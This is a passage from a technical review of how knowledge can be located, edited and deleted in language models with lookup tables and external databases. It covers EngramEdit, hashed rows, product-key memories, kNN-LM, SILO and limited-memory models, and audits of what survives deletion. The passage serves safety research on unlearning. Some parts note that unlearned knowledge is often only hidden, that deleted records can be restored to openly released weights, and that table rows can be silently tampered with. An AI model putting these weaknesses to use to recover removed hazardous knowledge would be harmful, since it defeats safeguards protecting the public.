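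In a follow-up from Goodfire, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations in a newer Qwen model, and its loss rose by only 2.9%. A second model, given short written descriptions of neurons, predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage, but the alternative was random text, which is easy to tell apart. Earlier that year, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a set of units as autoencoder features.

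Not everyone accepts the broader claim. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University described the essay as little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) qualifies the sparsity result with a test of 23 open models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token falls from 37.9% to 21.5% as models grow, but the largest model still needs about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest.

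The most relevant results for removal come from *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's fellowship program. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. One of their examples is a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that adds "John" both when a prompt is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it asks who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron's automatic description doesn't mention John.

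That neuron is readable once someone examines its output, but a developer couldn't delete it to remove knowledge of the hacking tool without also affecting knowledge of the Gospel. In a companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used neurons to examine models that others had made to unlearn the cybersecurity part of WMDP. Most of the unlearning methods appeared to hide the knowledge.

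If these findings hold up, the table's addresses are still far easier to list than the many neurons behind a fact, but its contents may be no easier to read, and could be harder. Cammarata argues that training groups related things together in a neuron. A hash function instead assigns phrases to rows by arithmetic, without regard to meaning, so a row is more likely than a neuron to hold an arbitrary mixture. Adding up a phrase's eight rows should help to separate the mixture, but no published test shows how well.

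### An audit of one harmless topic

Suppose an auditor wants to find everything a table holds about the Rosetta Stone, the inscribed slab that helped scholars decipher Egyptian hieroglyphs. The auditor starts with the obvious phrases. In a toy model with the simple remainder hash and 1,000 tokens, let "the" be token 7, "rosetta" token 412 and "stone" token 86. "Rosetta stone" becomes 412,086, and dividing by 613 leaves a remainder of 150. With two hash heads for each phrase length, the list looks like this:

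| Phrase | Number | Row in first head | Row in second head |
|---|---|---|---|
| the rosetta | 7,412 | 56 (of 613) | 603 (of 619) |
| rosetta stone | 412,086 | 150 (of 613) | 451 (of 619) |
| the rosetta stone | 7,412,086 | 554 (of 601) | 9 (of 607) |

Engram-27B has eight heads per phrase length and two modules, so the same three phrases would map to 48 rows. The calculation is exact and takes a fraction of a second.

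Some of what it finds is off topic. Rosetta Stone is also a company that sells language courses, and writers call many things "the Rosetta stone" of their field. All three meanings use these rows, as do any phrases that collide with them.

The omissions are more serious. "The stone from Rosetta" produces the phrases "the stone", "stone from", "from rosetta", "the stone from" and "stone from rosetta", none of which is on the list. Capital letters can also cause a miss. Engram merges single tokens that differ only in form, but this doesn't help if the tokenizer splits "ROSETTA" into different fragments from "Rosetta".

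A French text about "la pierre de Rosette" shares no phrases with the English list, so clearing the rows for that list does not remove what the table stores for the French phrases. Unlearning by further training can sometimes carry over from one language to another. Dehghanpour Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Amnesia*, found that similarity of syntax best predicted how unlearning in one language affects another.

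The auditor can extend the list by applying CRISP's selection step to rows instead of features. The auditor would hash a few thousand passages about the stone and a few thousand about other antiquities, then rank rows by how much more often the first set uses them. This would turn up phrases the auditor hadn't thought of, such as "demotic script" or "ptolemy v", still without running the model. Running the model afterwards could identify rows whose gates stay shut, which the auditor could discard. For a hazardous subject, the auditor would first need a good collection of dangerous documents in every language of interest.

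A list of phrases that name the Rosetta Stone does not cover a reader who asks when scholars carved "the slab that let Champollion read hieroglyphs". The auditor could add "let champollion" and "read hieroglyphs" to the list, but someone else could describe the stone by its museum, its three scripts or the soldiers who dug it up. Each description leads to different rows, many of which the model also uses for other subjects. The backbone connects these rows to one object through a hidden state that it computes from the whole sentence, and no list of phrases contains that state.

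## Whether one fact can be changed at its own rows

Changing one fact about a named person takes only a short list of phrases, though no list can cover everything a table holds on a subject. Cai and colleagues used such lists to override thousands of facts in Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Lite. The new answers usually held when the researchers reworded the question, and most other answers stayed the same. But the original table and backbone remained in the model unchanged, so the old facts were not removed.

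### How EngramEdit replaces a fact

One test fact is that the mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux, a French actress, is French. The edit has to make the model answer "English" instead.

EngramEdit first instructs the model to write four other wordings of the prompt "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is", with different words just before the name. These words need to vary because the edit acts at the name's last token, and the phrases that end there can include words from before the name.

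The next step finds a change in the table's output that produces the new answer. EngramEdit adds a trial vector δ to that output at the last token of the name, using the same δ for all five wordings. It then adjusts δ, in at most 25 steps, to minimize

average of −log p("English" | wording) + R(δ)

where p is the model's probability for the new answer. R penalizes large vectors and any change in how the model continues "Danielle Darrieux is a". No weights change at this stage.

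EngramEdit then divides δ among the phrases. LongCat-Flash-Lite looks up phrases of two, three and four tokens. Treating each word as one token, two of the wordings might use these phrases at "Darrieux":

| Wording | danielle darrieux | of danielle darrieux | tongue of danielle darrieux | by danielle darrieux | spoken by danielle darrieux |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
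| The language spoken by Danielle Darrieux is | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

These ones and zeros form the mapping matrix A. Each phrase j receives a change uⱼ, and the changes for the phrases in one wording should add up to δ. If U holds the changes and B holds the target for each wording, EngramEdit minimizes

‖AU − B‖² + Σ λⱼ‖uⱼ‖²

The penalty λⱼ is larger for short phrases and for phrases that are common in Wikipedia, since unrelated text is more likely to use them. The problem has an exact solution,

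U = (AᵀA + Λ)⁻¹AᵀB

where Λ is a diagonal matrix of the penalties.

With the paper's settings, λ for rare phrases is 0.41 for two tokens, 0.11 for three and 0.06 for four. In the example, "danielle darrieux" receives about 15% of δ, each three-word phrase 29% and each four-word phrase 53%. If five wordings all have different words before the name, the share for "danielle darrieux" rises to about 31%, because every wording uses it. The larger share helps with a new wording such as "Danielle Darrieux spoke the language", where that pair may be the only edited phrase.

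EngramEdit solves for 100 edits at a time, so when two facts share a phrase, its entry is a compromise between them. Cai and colleagues prove that a heavier penalty on frequently used phrases limits the average change in the table's output on unrelated text, but the proof doesn't cover the model's answers.

EngramEdit keeps a private vector for each edited phrase and adds it whenever the phrase appears, rather than writing the edit into the hashed rows. Hash collisions therefore can't mix one phrase's edit with another's.

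### Results on LongCat-Flash-Lite

The main test used CounterFact, a set of false replacement facts like the one about Darrieux. An edit succeeds if the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one, adjusted for length. For unrelated facts, the model should still prefer the original answer. The table below gives success rates after 2,000 edits.

| Method | What it changes | Edited prompts | New wordings | Unrelated facts |
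|---|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | – | 9.5% | 11.2% | 86.8% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Experts in one layer | 94.9% | 63.6% | 43.8% |
| MoEEdit, an editor for mixture-of-experts models | Experts in one layer | 99.1% | 67.1% | 63.5% |
| Memory fine-tuning at the name | Private vectors | 99.0% | 59.1% | 85.2% |
| Memory fine-tuning at every token | Hashed rows | 93.9% | 40.7% | 66.6% |
| EngramEdit | Private vectors | 99.5% | 97.0% | 85.2% |

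Much of EngramEdit's advantage on new wordings comes from the generated paraphrases. Without them, its success rate on new wordings was 75.0%. Two paraphrases raised it to 95.2%, and using more than four barely improved it further. When Cai and colleagues used the same paraphrases in memory fine-tuning at the name, its rate rose from 59.1% to 90.7%.

On ZsRE, a set of factual questions, accuracy on the edited questions rose from 36.9% to 97.3%, and accuracy on rewordings reached 93.7%. Accuracy on unrelated questions fell only from 41.6% to 38.3%, but this net change understates how many correct answers were lost. In a separate, longer run, about one in eight previously correct predictions were wrong after the first 2,000 edits, while a few wrong ones had become correct.

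CounterFact's score for unrelated facts also doesn't measure damage to other facts about the same subject, because its unrelated prompts concern other subjects, such as the native language of Montesquieu. The private vector for "danielle darrieux" enters the model in every sentence that names her, so changing it could also affect sentences about her films or birthplace. R(δ) should limit that effect. A developer who wanted to remove one dangerous fact about a virus and keep the facts that vaccine researchers need would have to know how well the other facts about that virus survive.

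Making many edits also did little general damage. After 5,000 edits, the model kept over 96% of its average score on six general language tests, each with 100 examples. The largest drop was on a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing.

The failures follow from how rows are looked up in the table. Of 4,000 new wordings, 78 (about 2%) contained no phrase that EngramEdit had edited for the fact, and these accounted for half of all failures on new wordings. The number was this low partly because CounterFact's rewordings still name the subject, and a name of several tokens contains the same phrases in any sentence. A question that describes Darrieux without naming her would probably contain none of the edited phrases.

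Shared phrases caused nearly all the failures on the edited prompts themselves. After 5,000 edits, only 433 facts shared an edited phrase with another fact, but 48 of the 49 failures were among them.

Phrase length also involves a trade-off, because changing longer phrases disturbs fewer unrelated facts but works for fewer new wordings. When EngramEdit changed only two-token phrases, the edit worked for 96.4% of new wordings, and 84.5% of unrelated facts kept their answers. With only four-token phrases, the figures were 57.8% and 87.4%. A developer who cleared phrases to delete a fact would probably face the same trade-off.

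### Combining edited facts

A third benchmark, MQuAKE, tests whether a model can combine edited facts. In one case, the edits make the football coach Fernando Santos a British citizen and Emmerson Mnangagwa the United Kingdom's head of state. The model must then name the head of state of the country where Santos is a citizen.

Across 3,000 such cases, the model edited with EngramEdit was right about 6% of the time when it had to answer directly. When it could write out its reasoning first, it was right about 25% of the time, compared with 8.5% for the best other method. Once the model has written "United Kingdom", that phrase brings in the private vector for the second edit, which nothing in the question does.

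Written reasoning may therefore make deletion from a table less reliable. If a developer clears the rows for some wordings of a fact, a model that reasons at length may produce a wording the developer missed and fetch the fact from the rows for that wording. Cai and colleagues did not test this.

### Why a replaced fact is still in the model

Success on CounterFact requires only that "English" become more probable than "French". "French" could still be the model's second choice.

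EngramEdit keeps all the original weights and stores its changes in private vectors, so anyone with the edited model can delete those vectors and recover the old model exactly. By Deeb and Roger's definition of removal, EngramEdit removes nothing, because the edited model's weights still contain all the information they had about the old answer.

Cai and colleagues tested how much the model depends on the private vectors by switching some of them off. The 2,000 edits had produced 9,253 edited phrases, and 5,850 of the 6,000 prompts in this test favored the new answer. When the vectors for the fact in question were switched off, fewer than five on average, 5,228 of those prompts stopped favoring the new answer. Switching off the same number of vectors for other facts caused no failures.

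This is good evidence that the new answer depends on those few vectors. But switching them off restores the original rows, so the test can't show whether "French" came from those rows or from the backbone.

A model with an even simpler table has a similar problem. Sadhukhan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *STEM*, replaced part of the computation in some feed-forward layers with a table that has one row per token. A layer's output becomes

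y = W_d(SiLU(W_g·x) ⊙ U[t])

where x is the hidden state, U[t] is the row for the current token t, SiLU is a simple function and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The matrices W_g and W_d are the same for every token.

The researchers gave the model the prompt "The capital of Spain is" but replaced the rows for "Spain" with those for "Germany" in every layer that had a table. The most probable answer changed from Madrid to Berlin. When they kept "United States" in the prompt but used the rows for the Czech Republic or California, the model wrote about Prague or Sacramento.

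The paper takes these swaps as a sign that much of the model's factual knowledge is in the rows. The swaps show that the rows can outweigh the prompt, since the token's ordinary embedding still stood for Spain. But the rows for "Germany" might only identify the country, while shared weights supply the link to Berlin. Switching from a country to a state was also easy, which fits that explanation. A better test of whether the rows store facts would change Spain's capital in the rows and leave everything else about Spain unchanged. The paper also presents the swaps as demonstrations and doesn't give a success rate over many facts.

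To use EngramEdit to remove a fact, a developer would have to make the model uncertain instead of giving it a new answer. They would also have to write the changes into the original rows, because a private vector that cancels the old answer is easy to delete. Even then, only a relearning test could show whether the backbone still stored the fact.

### Writing into the hashed rows

One method that Cai and colleagues compared with EngramEdit did write into the hashed rows, and it did much worse than EngramEdit on unrelated facts (66.6% against 85.2%). Collisions may be partly responsible. But the method also changed the rows for every token of the prompt, including common phrases such as "mother tongue of", so the comparison can't isolate the effect of collisions.

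Li (2026), in *User as Engram*, tested hashed rows more directly. Li wanted to build an assistant that remembers private facts about each user, such as the name of a cardiologist, and trained four small Engram models, the largest with 1.22 billion weights. To store a fact, the method overwrites the rows for the phrases at the end of a prompt such as "My cardiologist is Dr.", about 16 rows for each fact.

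In tests with 16 facts, the new rows opened their own gate, raising its value from 0.02 to 0.99. The model's internal values at every other position in the test sentences stayed the same to the last bit, because those positions fetched other rows. Storing all of a user's facts raised the model's loss on unrelated text by only 0.00005 bits per byte. The rise was 1.78 when Li stored the same facts with LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of extra weights which act on every token.

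Li's tables are small enough that the unrelated text should have fetched some of the overwritten rows through collisions. The tiny change in loss therefore suggests that one altered row among 16 does little harm.

The method has the same weakness with new wordings as EngramEdit. A fact written once transfers only to wordings that end in the same tokens, so Li wrote extra rows for each expected rewording, and the model then answered 96.9% of reworded prompts correctly. When questions required joining two stored facts, such as the name of a user's doctor and that doctor's employer, the model answered 90.6% correctly if they ended in the same words as the second fact, but only 12.9% if they didn't.

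Recall also depended on where the table enters the model. Writing the same facts into the early lookup instead of the late one cut recall from perfect to about a quarter, because all the layers above reworked the change. Early edits can still work, since EngramEdit succeeded at the input of LongCat-Flash-Lite by computing its target through the whole model. But released models put much or all of their table near the start, so a simple overwrite may be less effective in them than in Li's best case.

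Li's server puts the original rows back after each request, which deletes the user's facts completely. Like the corrections in Singh's INLAY, this works only for facts added after the main training.

### What clearing a row does to other phrases

A deletion that is hard to undo has to change the hashed rows, and other phrases use those rows too. The likely damage can be estimated for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which has eight hash heads for each phrase length and about 16 million rows per head. DeepSeek has not said how many different four-token phrases its training text contains, but if there are 1.6 billion, each row serves about 100 of them.

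Suppose a developer clears all eight rows for one four-token phrase in one of the model's two Engram modules. Each row also serves about 99 other phrases. Every head uses a different hash function, so the rows have almost none of these other phrases in common, and clearing them affects about 800 in total. Each of those phrases loses one of its eight rows, or an eighth of its four-token vector. It keeps its rows for two- and three-token phrases, so it loses one of the 24 rows that the module fetches.

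That is probably harmless, but the damage grows with the size of the deletion:

| Four-token phrases cleared | Share of each head's rows cleared | Other phrases that lose at least one row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost none | About 800 |
| 10,000 | 0.06% | 0.5%, or 8 million |
| 1 million | 6% | 39%, or about 630 million |

Deleting a single fact means covering only a few phrases, but deleting a whole hazardous subject, in every likely wording and language, could mean covering a great many. A deletion that covered a million phrases would affect much of what the table holds.

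A developer could reduce the damage by adjusting rows instead of clearing them. In principle, they could apply EngramEdit's equations to hashed rows, with each column of A standing for a row and a heavier penalty on rows that harmless text often uses. Cai and colleagues have not reported trying this.

Another option is to give important phrases rows of their own. *A Collision-Free Hot-Tier Extension for Engram-Style Conditional Memory* (Lin, 2026) tested this with the 100,000 most common phrases of each length, keeping the total number of weights the same. Validation loss was 4.4799, against 4.4809 with ordinary hashing, a difference much smaller than the variation between runs. Training was about 11% slower. The model was small, with a backbone of about 185 million weights, and was trained on only 82 million tokens.

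Private rows therefore seem to reduce accuracy only slightly, if at all, but they bring no gain that would lead developers to adopt them. Lin's version would help little with removal, because it gives private rows to common phrases, and the most dangerous phrases are probably rare. But a developer could add hazardous phrases to the list of those that get private rows, which has to be fixed before training. Clearing their rows later would not affect other phrases, though the backbone could still have learned the same facts.

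### Tables that share parts on purpose

Some newer designs increase sharing between phrases. Their developers object that collisions put phrases in the same row at random, so related phrases don't benefit from sharing.

Zhou, Gu and colleagues replace the separate hash tables with shared factors in *Tensorizing Engram*. Such a design builds the vector for "rosetta stone" by combining a factor for "rosetta" in one position with a factor for "stone" in the next. They report that their method matches or beats Engram-style tables with far fewer weights.

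Such a table has no row for "rosetta stone" that a developer could clear. Changing the factor for "stone" would also affect "kidney stone" and every other phrase with "stone" in that position. The design removes accidental collisions, but it would probably make a single phrase harder to delete because phrases with a word in the same position share a factor.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *FactorEngram*, keep a hashed row for each phrase but change what the row contains. The row holds a list of coefficients z, which mix vectors from a dictionary D that all phrases share:

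e = Σ αⱼzⱼdⱼ

Each dⱼ is a dictionary vector, and αⱼ is its own gate, which depends on the context. For "the bank", the model can use the part about money and suppress the part about rivers, while Engram's gate can only scale the whole vector. Training also pushes most coefficients toward zero, so each phrase depends mainly on a few dictionary vectors.

If one dictionary vector stood for a hazardous topic, removing it would change every phrase that used it, in any language, including any that a developer failed to list. But training gives the vectors no fixed meanings, and Yang and colleagues don't report looking for vectors that stand for topics, or deleting any. Different phrases can also still share a row.

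Developers also have limited reason to switch to FactorEngram so far. With a backbone of 340 million weights, it predicted Wikipedia text better, with a perplexity of 21.29 against Engram's 22.29. With 1 billion weights the two were almost equal, at 15.57 and 15.60, though FactorEngram was still clearly better at finding details in long texts.

### How many product-key rows a fact needs

In a product-key memory, the hidden state determines which rows are fetched, so different wordings of a fact can fetch some of the same rows. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) measured this overlap while teaching facts to a model built on a 1.3-billion-weight backbone, with one feed-forward layer replaced by a memory of a million rows.

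Their method changes only rows that are specific to the new text. For each row i, it computes

score(i) = c(i) / Σc(j) × log((|B| + 1) / (b(i) + 1))

where c(i) is how often the current batch of text fetches the row, the sum covers all rows, |B| is the number of batches of ordinary web text used for comparison, and b(i) is how many of them fetch the row. A row that every comparison batch uses scores zero, however often the new text fetches it. Training then changes only the highest-scoring rows, 500 at a time in the main test.

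The researchers taught the model 1,000 trivia facts in sequence, using paraphrases of each. Afterward, its score on a separate set of factual questions had fallen by 11%. The score fell by 89% when they taught the same facts by training all the weights of an ordinary model, and by 71% when they used LoRA. Changing a few well-chosen rows can therefore leave most of a model's knowledge intact, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to delete facts selectively.

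They then looked for the rows that every paraphrase of a fact shared with the matching question, and typically found 100 to 500. The wordings of one fact, that the cat in the British comedy *Rising Damp* was called Vienna, shared 169 rows, and training just 25 rows was enough for the model to answer correctly. A fact about the golfer Walter Hagen had 193 shared rows, and 100 rows had to be trained.

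These shared rows would be an obvious place to start deleting a fact, but erasing a fact is harder than adding one. The method can add "Vienna" by changing only enough rows to make it the model's top answer. A developer erasing it would have to deal with every row that could supply it, including rows fetched only for some wordings, and then with the backbone. Lin and colleagues did not test whether clearing the shared rows made an answer disappear.

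A follow-up, *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026), adds memory layers to models that have already been trained and tries another way of scoring rows. It too reports little forgetting. Clearing a table added this way could remove only what the model learned afterward.

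## What happens when records are deleted from an external store

Deletion at an address should work best in an external store, where people can read the records and search for a particular one, such as the record listing Ottawa as Canada's capital. Problems that arise even there are likely to affect lookup memories too. The experiments used novels, invented people and ordinary facts, not hazardous knowledge.

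### Three older designs

Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, found a way to give a finished model more text without training it further. Their design, kNN-LM (for "k nearest neighbors"), runs the model over a body of text and saves a pair for every word: a vector that represents the context before the word, and the word itself. When the model later reads "The capital of Canada is", it finds the saved contexts with the most similar vectors and checks which words followed them. If dᵢ is the distance to neighbor i, then

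p_kNN(y) ∝ Σ exp(−dᵢ), summed over the neighbors that the word y followed

p(y) = λ·p_kNN(y) + (1 − λ)·p_LM(y)

where p_LM is the model's own prediction and λ sets how much weight the store gets.

A model trained on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia had a perplexity of 19.6. With a store built from 3 billion tokens, its perplexity fell to 13.7, better than the 15.2 of a model trained on all 3 billion. The store helped most with rare patterns such as names and facts.

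In their main experiment, Khandelwal and colleagues built the store from the model's own training text. The store improved perplexity from 18.7 to 16.1. Deleting an entry from such a store would remove only that entry's contribution to the improvement, because the weights had already learned from the same text.

RETRO, which Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens*, uses a store during training as well. It splits text into chunks of 64 tokens, finds similar passages in a database of up to 1.75 trillion tokens, and reads them through extra attention layers. With retrieval switched off, RETRO predicted text only slightly worse than an ordinary model, so its weights had learned much the same things even though the database was available throughout training.

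In *SILO Language Models*, Min, Gururangan and colleagues (2023) trained a model with 1.3 billion weights only on public-domain and permissively licensed text, to reduce the legal risk of training on copyrighted work. They put copyrighted and private text in a kNN-LM store that the model used only at inference. On eight kinds of text, most of them poorly covered by the training data, the store lowered average perplexity from 19.0 to 12.0. Pythia, a similar model trained mostly on restricted text, had an average perplexity of 11.3.

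"SILO Language Models" tested deletion by measuring how well SILO predicted each of the seven Harry Potter novels. The store never included the novel being tested, but it could include the other six.

| Setup | Average perplexity on the novels |
|---|---|
| SILO, store includes the other six novels | 12.9 |
| SILO, store of other books only | 16.5 |
| SILO, no store | 17.4 |
| Pythia | 10.1 |

Deleting the novels removed most of the benefit of the store. The remaining gap between 16.5 and 17.4 presumably comes from other fiction. Min and colleagues say that deleted text is guaranteed not to contribute to any prediction. That guarantee holds because SILO never trained on the text in the store. But it covers only the deleted text, so the model could still know something about Harry Potter from other sources, such as the forum posts in its training data.

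SILO therefore depends on sorting the training text correctly. Documents often state their license, but it is harder to judge whether they contain hazardous knowledge.

### Limited-memory language models

Limited-memory language models (LMLMs), the database models that Zhao and colleagues first described in 2025, train on text that contains the facts. The updated paper, *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues, 2026), covers four models with 124 million to 382 million weights.

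The team first had GPT-4o mark the facts in 1,000 documents. GPT-4o could see each whole passage, so some of its database lookups depended on words that came later, which a model writing from left to right would not have. A second model helped the team identify and discard the worst tenth of the lookups. A third model learned from the rest and annotated the full training text, about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia. This produced a database of 54.6 million records. An annotated sentence looks like this:

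Napoleon was born on [look up: Napoleon, birth date → August 15, 1769] August 15, 1769.

The date appears twice. The training loss excludes the first copy, which is the returned value. It includes the second, but the model can predict that one by copying the first. Training therefore does little to store the date in the model's weights.

When someone asks about Napoleon, the model writes the start of the sentence and then a lookup with his name and the relation it needs. The program pauses the model and compares the lookup with the records by similarity of meaning. If the best match scores at least 0.6, the program inserts that record's value and the model continues. Otherwise it inserts "unknown".

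The results for the largest LMLM are below. FactScore is the share of claims in generated biographies that a trusted source supports. T-REx tests whether a model can complete a factual statement. The PopQA questions here are about less popular subjects.

| Test | Ordinary model, 382 million weights | LMLM, 382 million | LMLM with database off | Llama 2, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactScore | 14.0% | 31.9% | 12.8% | 34.0% |
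| T-REx | 52.0% | 58.1% | 38.5% | 60.5% |
| PopQA | 22.7% | 50.8% | – | 29.2% |

With its database, the LMLM comes close to a model with 18 times as many weights on two tests and scores far higher on the third. This comparison somewhat favors the LMLM, because it trained only on Wikipedia, which suits these tests, and its weight count doesn't include the 54.6 million records in the database. The comparison with the ordinary model is fairer, since both trained on the same text. On five tests of general language understanding, LMLMs did about as well as ordinary models.

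For the unlearning test, the team taught an existing model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, to use lookups and then trained it on TOFU, which has 20 questions about each of 200 invented authors. They deleted the records for ten of the authors (5%) without changing any weights. TOFU uses a statistical test to compare the result with a model never trained on those ten, and a p-value above 0.05 means the test can't reliably tell the two apart. The LMLM passed and kept all its general usefulness. A model unlearned with negative preference optimization, a leading method that changes the weights, lost some of its usefulness.

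This is a strong result for facts that first appear in a model's annotated training text. But the authors are invented, so Llama couldn't have learned about them in its original training. Deleting a record about Napoleon from the same system would leave whatever Llama had already learned about him. The team also assumed that the database contained every fact about the authors in TOFU. In a large body of real text, the annotating model would miss some facts, and the language model would then learn those in the usual way.

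### Why the loss matters more than the database

Many current systems use retrieval-augmented generation, which searches a collection of documents and puts the best matches into the prompt. Zhao and colleagues point out that the models in these systems still have facts in their weights. If someone deletes the encyclopedia entry on Canada, the model can still name Ottawa as the capital. RETRO shows that training with a database doesn't prevent this.

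Two training runs on TOFU come closest to a direct comparison. The model quickly became good at predicting looked-up values when they counted toward the loss, but its predictions stayed poor when they didn't. Lookups were possible in both runs, so the difference came from the loss. This result is partly built into the method, because a model that never practices predicting a value after a lookup is unlikely to do it well. It also doesn't rule out that the model could produce the fact in some other way.

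*Models Designed to Forget* (2026) provides separate evidence from image classifiers. Researchers added an editable memory to a normally trained classifier of skin images, then deleted some of the entries. Attackers could still find substantial signs of which images the classifier had trained on. A model trained to handle deletion stayed much closer to one retrained without the deleted images.

However, the weights still hold some facts when values are left out of the loss. With the database off, the largest LMLM still completed 38.5% of T-REx statements, about three quarters of the ordinary model's score, and its FactScore was almost the same as the ordinary model's. The smallest LMLM, also without its database, had a higher FactScore than the ordinary model, 14.9% against 10.7%.

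Some of these answers are probably guesses. One T-REx statement describes Jaideep Sahni as "an Indian" followed by a missing word, and someone who has never heard of him could reasonably guess "actor". But guessing may not explain all of them, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that "some knowledge still remains unremoved".

### What the model could still answer after deletion

Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, checked whether facts remained available one at a time. They used the released 382-million-weight LMLM and asked each question in three conditions:

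1. The record is in the database and the model can look it up.
2. The record is gone, but the model can still search the rest of the database.
3. The record is gone and lookups are off.

For a fact f, let L(f) be 1 if the model is right in the third condition and 0 otherwise. A correct answer there must come from the weights or a guess. Let R(f) be 1 if the model is right in the second condition but wrong in the third, and 0 otherwise. When R(f) is 1, the remaining records supplied the answer. The averages of L and R over many facts give the share of facts answered in each way.

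Before each test, Raeesi and Roed deleted the record of a fact and any others that stated it under known alternative names. They ran 12,228 such tests, using six styles of question and 13 databases. One database was released with the LMLM, and the other 12 were small collections about countries, politicians and sports, designed to make deletion difficult in different ways.

| Database | What it contains | Correct before deletion | Still answered after deletion |
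|---|---|---|---|
| Released | Facts from Wikipedia | About 46% | 0.7% |
| Base | One record per fact | About 33% | 3.7% |
| Alias | Facts under alternative names | About 33% | 6.2% |
| Collision | Extra records with similar subjects but different answers | About 46% | 7.2% |
| Noise | Extra records that give the same answer in other words | About 33% | 13.6% |

Almost all the answers that survived deletion came from other records. The model's weights produced the exact answer in only 0.11% of tests. In one Noise example, Raeesi and Roed deleted the record that gave Washington, D.C. as the capital of the United States. The database still listed Washington, D.C. as the "Seat of Government" in its record for "Government of United States", so the model retrieved that record and answered correctly.

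The Noise average understates how many questions the model could still answer about some subjects after deletion. The model answered almost no questions about politicians in that set even before deletion, so deletion could hardly lower that score. For countries, it still answered 23% to 46% of questions after deletion, depending on how they were worded.

The audit's setup may also make the figures look worse than they would be in practice. Zhao and colleagues' program returns "unknown" when no record is similar enough, but the audit's program returned the closest record anyway. This probably explains some of the successes in the Base databases, where no second record stated the fact. If someone deletes the record of France's currency, for example, the closest remaining record might be Germany's, and "euro" would be right by luck. Returning the closest record can also produce false answers.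 In a Collision example, the model gave New York City as the capital because it found the record for the country's largest city.

The 0.7% for the released database is encouraging but rests on 600 tests, of which the model got four right. Raeesi and Roed leave testing at the full scale of 54.6 million records to future work. A larger database is more likely to contain a second record that reveals the answer.

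They conclude that the limits of unlearning depend mainly on "the database administrator" rather than on the model. They suggest deleting every record whose meaning is close enough to the target's, or storing alternative wordings as pointers to a single record. Deleting by similarity would also remove some harmless records. For example, a loose enough similarity threshold for deleting the record of the United States' capital could also delete the record of its largest city.

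#### How far to trust the figure for the weights

The 0.11% figure may understate what the weights contain, because an answer counted only if it matched the correct one exactly. The model usually returned a short value when lookups were on, but with lookups off it often wrote a longer answer, which scored zero even if it included the correct word.

The paper's word-by-word results suggest that this happened. With lookups off, the model's outputs contained less than 10% of the words in the correct answers in almost every test. But when the prompt was the start of a passage about a country, the share was 13% to 18% in three of the four databases. It was 18% in the Base database, even though the exact-match score there was zero. Some of these matches may be common words or lucky guesses, but the true rate for such prompts could be well above 0.11%.

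The setup may also have suppressed answers the model could otherwise have produced. The audit's settings pushed the model to start lookups, and in the audit's example of the third condition, the lookup returns "unknown". The model may be less likely to give an answer after that word. Zhao and colleagues say they did not train the model for this situation. The model did much better with its database off on T-REx, where it could continue the sentence when a lookup found nothing and a correct word anywhere in its first five counted.

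Both papers report that an LMLM depends heavily on its database, but neither establishes how little knowledge its weights contain. Deeb and Roger's retraining test, run with lookups off, would check this more rigorously.

### Proving a deletion and inserting a falsehood

An outside inspector can search a database to confirm that a record is missing, but can't search a model's ordinary weights in the same way. Singh presents this as an advantage of INLAY, which keeps corrections in rows beside a frozen model. When no row applies, the output is identical to the original model's. Singh suggests that such a memory could support attestable deletion, which a company can prove to others, as privacy laws may require. The paper does not claim that INLAY meets any legal standard.

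To verify that a correction someone added to INLAY has been deleted, the inspector only needs to confirm that the row is gone. For a fact that the model might also have learned in training, the inspector would need to test the weights as well.

A table that is easy to delete from is also easy to tamper with. INLAY can write a new row in 5 to 15 milliseconds without any training, and the row then overrides the model's own answer. An unlogged write to a table could go unnoticed, whereas changing weights takes more equipment and usually leaves more evidence. Singh therefore recommends protecting the table as strictly as the weights.

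A false row can also affect questions other than the one it was written for. INLAY has to determine whether a stored correction applies to each question, and it often errs when the question is about the same person but a different fact. In one test, it applied corrections in 97% of the cases where it should not have. An added check reduced this only to 67%. A user would see a confident answer with no sign that it came from the wrong row.

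### Copies and replacement stores

Deleting a record from one store doesn't delete copies made from it. *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens in AI agents, which keep notes and use tools such as web search. A fact from a conversation may end up in a summary, a search index and a user profile. Deleting the conversation leaves the other three copies, and even if someone clears them all, the agent might find the fact again online.

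The model can also still use a store. A model trained only on Wikipedia predicted novels badly, but when Khandelwal and colleagues connected it to a store built from books, its perplexity on novels fell from 34.8 to 20.5 with no further training. SILO improved in the same way. These results show how much knowledge a model can gain from text that its developer left out of training, and that text could cover hazardous subjects.

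A company that runs a model on its own servers can control which stores the model reads. Once the weights are released openly, anyone can connect them to another database or restore the deleted records from an old copy. Even a model trained without hazardous text can use such text when a user puts it in the prompt. The user has to obtain the text first, so deletion still keeps the model from helping people who don't have it.

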